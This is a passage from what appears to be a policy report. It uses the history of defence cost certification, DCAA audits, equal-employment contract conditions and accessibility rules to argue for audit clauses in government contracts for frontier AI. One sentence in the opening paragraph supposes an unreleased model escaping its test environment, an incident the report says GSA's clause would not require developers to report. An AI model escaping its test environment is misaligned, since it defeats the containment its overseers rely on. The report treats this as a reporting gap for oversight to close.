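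His most hopeful evidence is that voluntary reporting of cyberattacks had been patchy, but more companies took part when contract terms called for it, because they wanted the work. AI incidents are harder to define, since a model can cause harm while working as intended and without any attacker. GSA's AI clause covers only incidents that may affect government data, so a developer could comply without reporting that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. An audit clause would have to name such events.

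Supporters of audit conditions often propose starting with a company's own statements and adding verification once auditors are ready. The Pentagon did this, and the temporary arrangement lasted about nine years. On the same timeline, a clause signed in January 2027 would not bring in outside auditors until around 2036. FedRAMP had assessors from its first day, though they were imperfect and the provider paid them. An agency that can afford only a limited audit at first would do better to buy an AAL-1 audit now, with a fixed date for moving to AAL-2, than to collect signed assurances while it waits for a more thorough audit.

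## What defence cost audits and equal-employment conditions show

The Pentagon relied on signed assurances long before it applied them to cybersecurity. In the late 1950s it began asking contractors to certify the cost figures behind their prices, and in 1962 Congress wrote that requirement into law. In the same decade, presidents made equal employment opportunity a condition of most federal contracts by executive order, but Congress never enacted it. The cost rules are still in force, though weaker than they were. The employment order lasted almost sixty years, until a president revoked it in January 2025.

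### From a certificate to a statute

During the Korean War, the armed services bought more through negotiation and less through sealed bids. In 1951 Congress gave GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, the right to see any records directly relevant to a negotiated contract, including subcontractors' records. GAO began an intensive review of defence contracts in 1956 and sent Congress a series of reports from 1957. Keller (1968), *Role of the General Accounting Office in the Enactment and Implementation*, a speech by GAO's general counsel, describes these reports. GAO found many cases of overpricing caused by inflated or mistaken cost estimates, but did not conclude that most contractors had deliberately misled the government. Officials often knew less than the company about what the work would cost and had no rival bid to compare. An agency that buys a frontier model today is in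 much the same position when it judges the model's safety.

The Air Force introduced an early certificate in 1958, and a regulation extended the idea to all the services in October 1959. Contractors had to certify that their cost data was current, complete and correct for contracts above $100,000 that had neither effective competition nor a market price. But the regulation did not let the government reduce the price if the data was wrong. The House passed a bill to fix this for some contracts in June 1960. A Senate committee thought the Pentagon could solve most of its problems administratively, and the bill died. In January 1961 the Pentagon added a price-reduction clause by regulation and applied it to more types of contract than the committee had asked for.

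The executive branch therefore had a certificate and a remedy without a new statute, and the Defense Department argued that it needed nothing more. GAO then found that the Air Force applied the certificate diligently to its main contracts, but that officials had skipped it in about half of the Army and Navy contracts where it was required. Lanoue (1968), in *The "Truth-in-Negotiating" Clause of P.L. 87-653*, quotes the figures that Representative Carl Vinson gave a Senate committee in 1962. Of 364 prime contracts signed under the regulations, 121, worth $253 million, had no certified data. Vinson said that the point of a law was to make sure officials followed the rule.

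The Truth in Negotiations Act became law on 10 September 1962. Aircraft manufacturers had opposed it as unnecessary, and contractors complained afterwards about exposing trade secrets, extra paperwork, vague terms and liability for their subcontractors' data. Technology companies made similar complaints about GSA's AI clause in 2026. Lanoue notes that, under the earlier arrangement, decisions indicated that a procurement regulation did not bind a contractor unless the contract specifically included it, so an official who left out the clause could lose the government's remedy.

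This history is encouraging for people who want to start with contract terms, because a regulation led to a statute within three years. But GAO needed access to contractors' records to show that officials were ignoring the regulation, and Congress had already granted it that access. An AI audit condition would start without such a right, so a government that wanted the same evidence would have to let an outside body, such as its national audit office, check how often agencies use the clause.

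### Honest mistakes and carloads of records

Under the 1962 act, the government can reduce the price even if the contractor made an honest mistake. In 1963, the bill's sponsor tried to limit this to errors the contractor knew about, but his proposal never got a hearing. Keller defended the broader rule, arguing that other laws already dealt with fraud, while this one was meant to correct a price based on bad information. An audit clause could work similarly. If a developer accidentally left a model off the auditor's list, it would pay for the extra testing, and the agency wouldn't have to prove deception under the False Claims Act.

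The first disputes also raised the question of what counts as disclosure. In a case about missile guidance equipment, a contract appeals board suggested that data counted as submitted if government auditors could have looked at it. Keller asked whether a company could hand over 20 file cabinets or two carloads of records. The Pentagon's revised rules of November 1967 did not allow this and required contractors to identify the relevant data in writing. A frontier developer could overwhelm an auditor more easily, by providing a login to a million internal documents. A contract should therefore require the developer to identify the records relevant to each question.

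Proving loss was difficult even when the dispute was only about money. Lanoue reports that in the guidance case the board required the government to show that the data was defective, that it had raised the price, and that the increase was an exact amount. The government won that case, in which the disputed profit was $45,529 on a $15 million contract, but lost the next two. An agency that didn't get a proper safety audit would have far more trouble calculating its loss, so the clause should set the price reduction in advance.

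### A standing auditor

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set up the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) by his own order in June 1965, according to the agency's *A look back to the 60's* (2025). The 1962 act had not created an audit agency. DCAA opened on 1 July. Until then, each military branch had audited its contracts to its own standards, according to DCAA's *A new chapter after six decades* (2025).

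Even with a single agency, the Pentagon took until November 1967 to direct its auditors to check contractors' price data against actual costs after award. GAO had been recommending this for some time, and the certificate had applied to all the services for eight years. The Pentagon's later delay of about nine years over cybersecurity was therefore not unusual.

DCAA may examine a contractor's accounts, records and business systems. It reviews estimates before a contract is signed and checks bills, claims and compliance with the act afterwards. It advises contracting officers, who decide what to do with its findings. DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025) counts about 4,000 employees, nearly nine in ten of them auditors. Far fewer people work in the whole field of frontier AI safety evaluation. About 130 of DCAA's 220 offices are located with contractors.

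The agency's results for the 2024 fiscal year varied considerably by type of audit:

| Audit | Net savings | Savings per dollar spent | Share of questioned amounts upheld | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed prices, usually before award | $1.99 billion | $11.70 | 57.9% | 96 days |
| Costs already incurred | $0.85 billion | $3.50 | 31.4% | 204 days |
| Business systems, accounting standards and certified data | $2.00 billion | $11.30 | 53.2% | 291 days |
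| Claims and terminated contracts | $0.25 billion | $2.00 | 45.4% | 175 days |

The $5.1 billion total is partly an estimate, because $1.7 billion of it is the value DCAA itself assigned to better business systems and accounting. Without that sum, DCAA saved about $4.80 for each dollar it spent, which is less than the $7.20 it reports but still a good return. Audits of proposed prices saved over three times as much per dollar as audits of past costs, which supports auditing a frontier developer before an agency depends on its model.

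Contracting officers agreed with auditors on just under half of the money the auditors questioned. Some of the rest may reflect compromises rather than mistakes by auditors. These auditors had detailed written rules on which costs a contractor may charge, whereas AI auditors have no agreed threshold for adequate safeguards. An agency should therefore expect more disagreement over an AI audit and should decide beforehand who will resolve it.

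The prospect of an audit also affects what contractors submit. In 2024 they withdrew $4.2 billion from their cost claims because they expected an audit or because an auditor had pointed out an error. That is almost five times what the agency saved through completed audits of past costs, though nobody can tell how much they would have withdrawn anyway.

A standing auditor can still fall behind or lose staff. DCAA once had a large backlog. GAO says the agency had mostly cleared it by the end of fiscal year 2018, largely by auditing a sample of lower-risk submissions. Litigation by one contractor also held up audits of cost submissions dating back to 2012. DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis* reports that the agency lost employees to the government's deferred resignation programme in 2025 but still achieved savings of $5.3 billion.

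### Exemptions for commercial products and newcomers

The 1962 act exempted commercial items that a company sold to the public in substantial quantities at catalogue or market prices. This was sensible because other customers had already tested the price. But ordinary customers can't test safety in the same way, because they can't see how a developer secures its weights or decides on releases. An AI audit law with the same exemption would leave out most of what frontier developers sell.

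DCAA's audits are also generally limited to negotiated contracts under Part 15 of the FAR. For other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI developers, it can offer advice. In fiscal year 2024 it examined $557 million related to such agreements, compared with nearly $600 billion in its audits.

Rising thresholds have exempted more contracts from the requirement to provide certified pricing data. POGO (2022), testimony by a group that investigates government waste, describes TransDigm, which sells spare parts to the military. Between January 2017 and June 2019, more than 95% of its deals fell below the threshold, then $750,000, so officials couldn't require certified data to check its prices. The threshold was $2 million by the time of Neenan (2023), *Department of Defense Contract Pricing*, a report for Congress. It has since risen from $2.5 million to $10 million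 for contracts signed after 30 June 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). The original 1962 threshold of $100,000 would be about $1.1 million in today's prices, so the new threshold is about nine times as high in real terms.

The defence policy act of December 2025, which set this threshold, also exempted "nontraditional" defence contractors from providing certified cost data and from the rules on allowable costs, according to the National Law Review. The category broadly covers companies that have not recently held contracts under the full cost accounting rules, so it probably includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The procurement lawyer Dan Ramish told Federal News Network, in *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025), that the Pentagon could not abandon cost rules completely because separate statutes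 restrict charges for items such as alcohol. He expected the Pentagon to replace about 75 pages of rules with something much shorter.

Congress made these changes, and Gledhill reports that they had broad support in the defence industry. Because the cost rules were set by statute, no president could remove them alone, but Congress could. The exemptions also suggest how to define an AI audit duty. A threshold based on the size of each contract would be easy to avoid, since officials can begin with a small commitment, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI. Dividing an order into smaller contracts would not affect a threshold based on the developer's total revenue or computing budget, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed.

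### Equal employment as a contract term

President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in the defence industry by executive order in 1941 and created a committee to hear complaints. The committee closed in 1946 after Congress cut off its money. Later presidents set up their own committees. President Kennedy's order of March 1961 required contractors to take "affirmative action" to ensure equal treatment. President Johnson replaced that order with Executive Order 11246 in September 1965 and made the Labor Department responsible for enforcement.

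Under Executive Order 11246, every covered contractor promised not to discriminate. Contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more also had to write a plan for each workplace, comparing its workforce with the pool of qualified workers and setting goals where women or minorities were underrepresented. These duties normally applied to all of a company's workplaces, including those that did no government work. The order is therefore a useful precedent for a condition that covers a whole company, although the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already banned discrimination in hiring, and no equivalent federal law covers frontier AI safety.

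The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs enforced the order mainly through compliance reviews. It selected a workplace and asked for its plan and data on hiring, promotion and pay. Officials examined these documents, and if they saw a possible problem, they could interview staff and inspect records on site. If they found a violation, they usually negotiated an agreement in which the contractor changed its practices and sometimes paid compensation. If the contractor refused, they could bring the case before an administrative judge, and the final penalty was exclusion from federal contracts.

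Most contractors had little reason to expect a review. GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016) found that the office reviewed about 2% of contractors' workplaces a year, a rate of one review per workplace every 50 years on average. GAO also found that about 85% of those selected for review failed to submit their written plan within the required 30 days. This suggests that many had no plan ready, though some may have just been slow to send it. Contractors were rarely excluded throughout the order's history, which is consistent with agencies' reluctance to terminate AI suppliers they need. With perhaps ten frontier developers to cover, an audit programme could at least visit each one every year.

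### What the employment condition changed

The condition had some effect despite weak enforcement. The best evidence comes from the annual reports in which larger private employers list their staff by race, sex and type of job. Conrad Miller, in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), used these reports to follow workplaces from 1978 to 2004. He compared workforce changes before and after a workplace first became a federal contractor with changes at workplaces that became contractors at other times or never did.

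Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the order had raised the black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or about four more black employees in a workplace of 500. The share kept growing at a similar rate after the employer stopped being a contractor and no longer had to comply. Miller argues that this was partly because the order had led employers to improve how they screened applicants, and they kept the better methods.

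Fidan Ana Kurtulus reached a compatible result in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (2016), a study of more than 100,000 large firms from 1973 to 2003. Black and Native American workers gained most, mainly in a firm's first four years as a contractor, and the gains lasted after the contracts ended. The effect was strongest in the 1970s and early 1980s and much weaker after that.

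Neither study is an experiment. Companies choose to seek government contracts, and a firm that wins one may change its hiring for other reasons, such as rapid growth. Comparing each workplace with its own past controls for many fixed differences between employers, but not for every change that coincides with a new contract. Even so, the results after contracts ended are hard to explain if employers complied only to keep the government's business.

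An audit condition might have a similar lasting effect on a developer. A company that has built a system for logging training runs and recording release decisions may keep using it after the contract ends because it helps the company's own managers. The comparison is weaker for duties that take money or time without helping the company. A developer that had delayed releases so that an auditor could finish testing would have a strong commercial reason to stop delaying them once the contract ended.

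### Revocation and the opposite certification

President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025. Contractors could keep following the old rules for 90 days, but the Labor Department stopped enforcing them within days. The revoking order also introduced the certification against unlawful diversity programmes. Tillipman notes that a more specific contract clause followed in 2026 and that the requirements led to litigation. Some companies that had written affirmative action plans for decades now had to consider whether parts of those plans could expose them to a claim under the False Claims Act.

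The same office also enforced two conditions that Congress had written into law, in 1973 for workers with disabilities and in 1974 for veterans. Both required contractors to take affirmative action, and both remained in force when the president revoked Johnson's order. The two statutes are closely comparable to the order because they applied to many of the same companies and involved similar paperwork and reviews. But part of the difference in outcome was political, since race and sex preferences had become far more controversial than help for veterans. Congress might also have repealed the order's requirements by 2025 if they had been a statute.

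### Accessible technology

Congress created Section 508, the accessibility rule for federal technology purchases, through legislation in 1986. That version achieved little because it had no effective enforcement. In 1998 Congress required binding technical standards and allowed people to bring complaints against agencies. The standards cover things a buyer can test, such as whether a website works without a mouse.

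Section 508 also changed products sold to everyone, and Tillipman thinks that Congress using procurement directly in this way is the cleanest way to turn a purchasing standard into a market standard. But vendors largely describe their own products' conformance, and the rule does not depend on a central inspectorate. Self-reporting is easier to accept for a website, which any customer can test, than for a frontier developer's internal security.

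### Features that went with survival

| Condition | Legal basis | Who checked | Standard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified cost data | Regulation, then statute in 1962 | GAO, and a standing audit agency from 1965 | Complete, accurate and current data, with price corrections | In force, with a higher threshold and more exemptions |
| Executive Order 11246 | Presidential order | A standing office that reviewed about 2% of workplaces a year | Written plans and goals; discrimination judged case by case | Revoked in 2025 |
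| Duties towards disabled workers and veterans | Statutes of 1973 and 1974 | The same office | Similar plans and reviews | Still in statute |
| Accessible technology | Statute, with binding standards since 1998 | Agencies, largely through vendors' own reports | Published technical criteria | In force |

The clearest difference between the conditions that survived and the one that did not is codification. FedRAMP and CMMC also gained a firmer legal basis over time. Four cases can't prove that a statute is necessary, and Johnson's order lasted longer than most AI contracts will. But it lasted only because each new president chose to keep it.

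Having a standing auditor made the conditions work much better, but it did not save the employment order. DCAA can point to billions of dollars in savings each year, which gives Congress a reason to keep funding it even while exempting more contracts. The cost rules also benefited from a measurable standard, because an auditor can compare a contractor's certified figure with its records. Section 508 shows that a clear standard can last without a central auditor when customers can test the product themselves. To check a frontier developer's internal practices, a government would probably need both a clear standard and a standing auditor.

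Industry support is harder to interpret. The National Association of Manufacturers defended affirmative action in the mid-1980s, when some Reagan administration officials wanted to weaken Johnson's order, and the order survived. Forty years later, the order had no comparable protection. Contractors opposed the cost statute from the beginning and failed to stop it, but have since helped to narrow it. Company support therefore seems to affect how much of a condition survives more than whether it survives. Developers that have already paid for audits may become useful allies, because they will want their competitors to bear the same cost.
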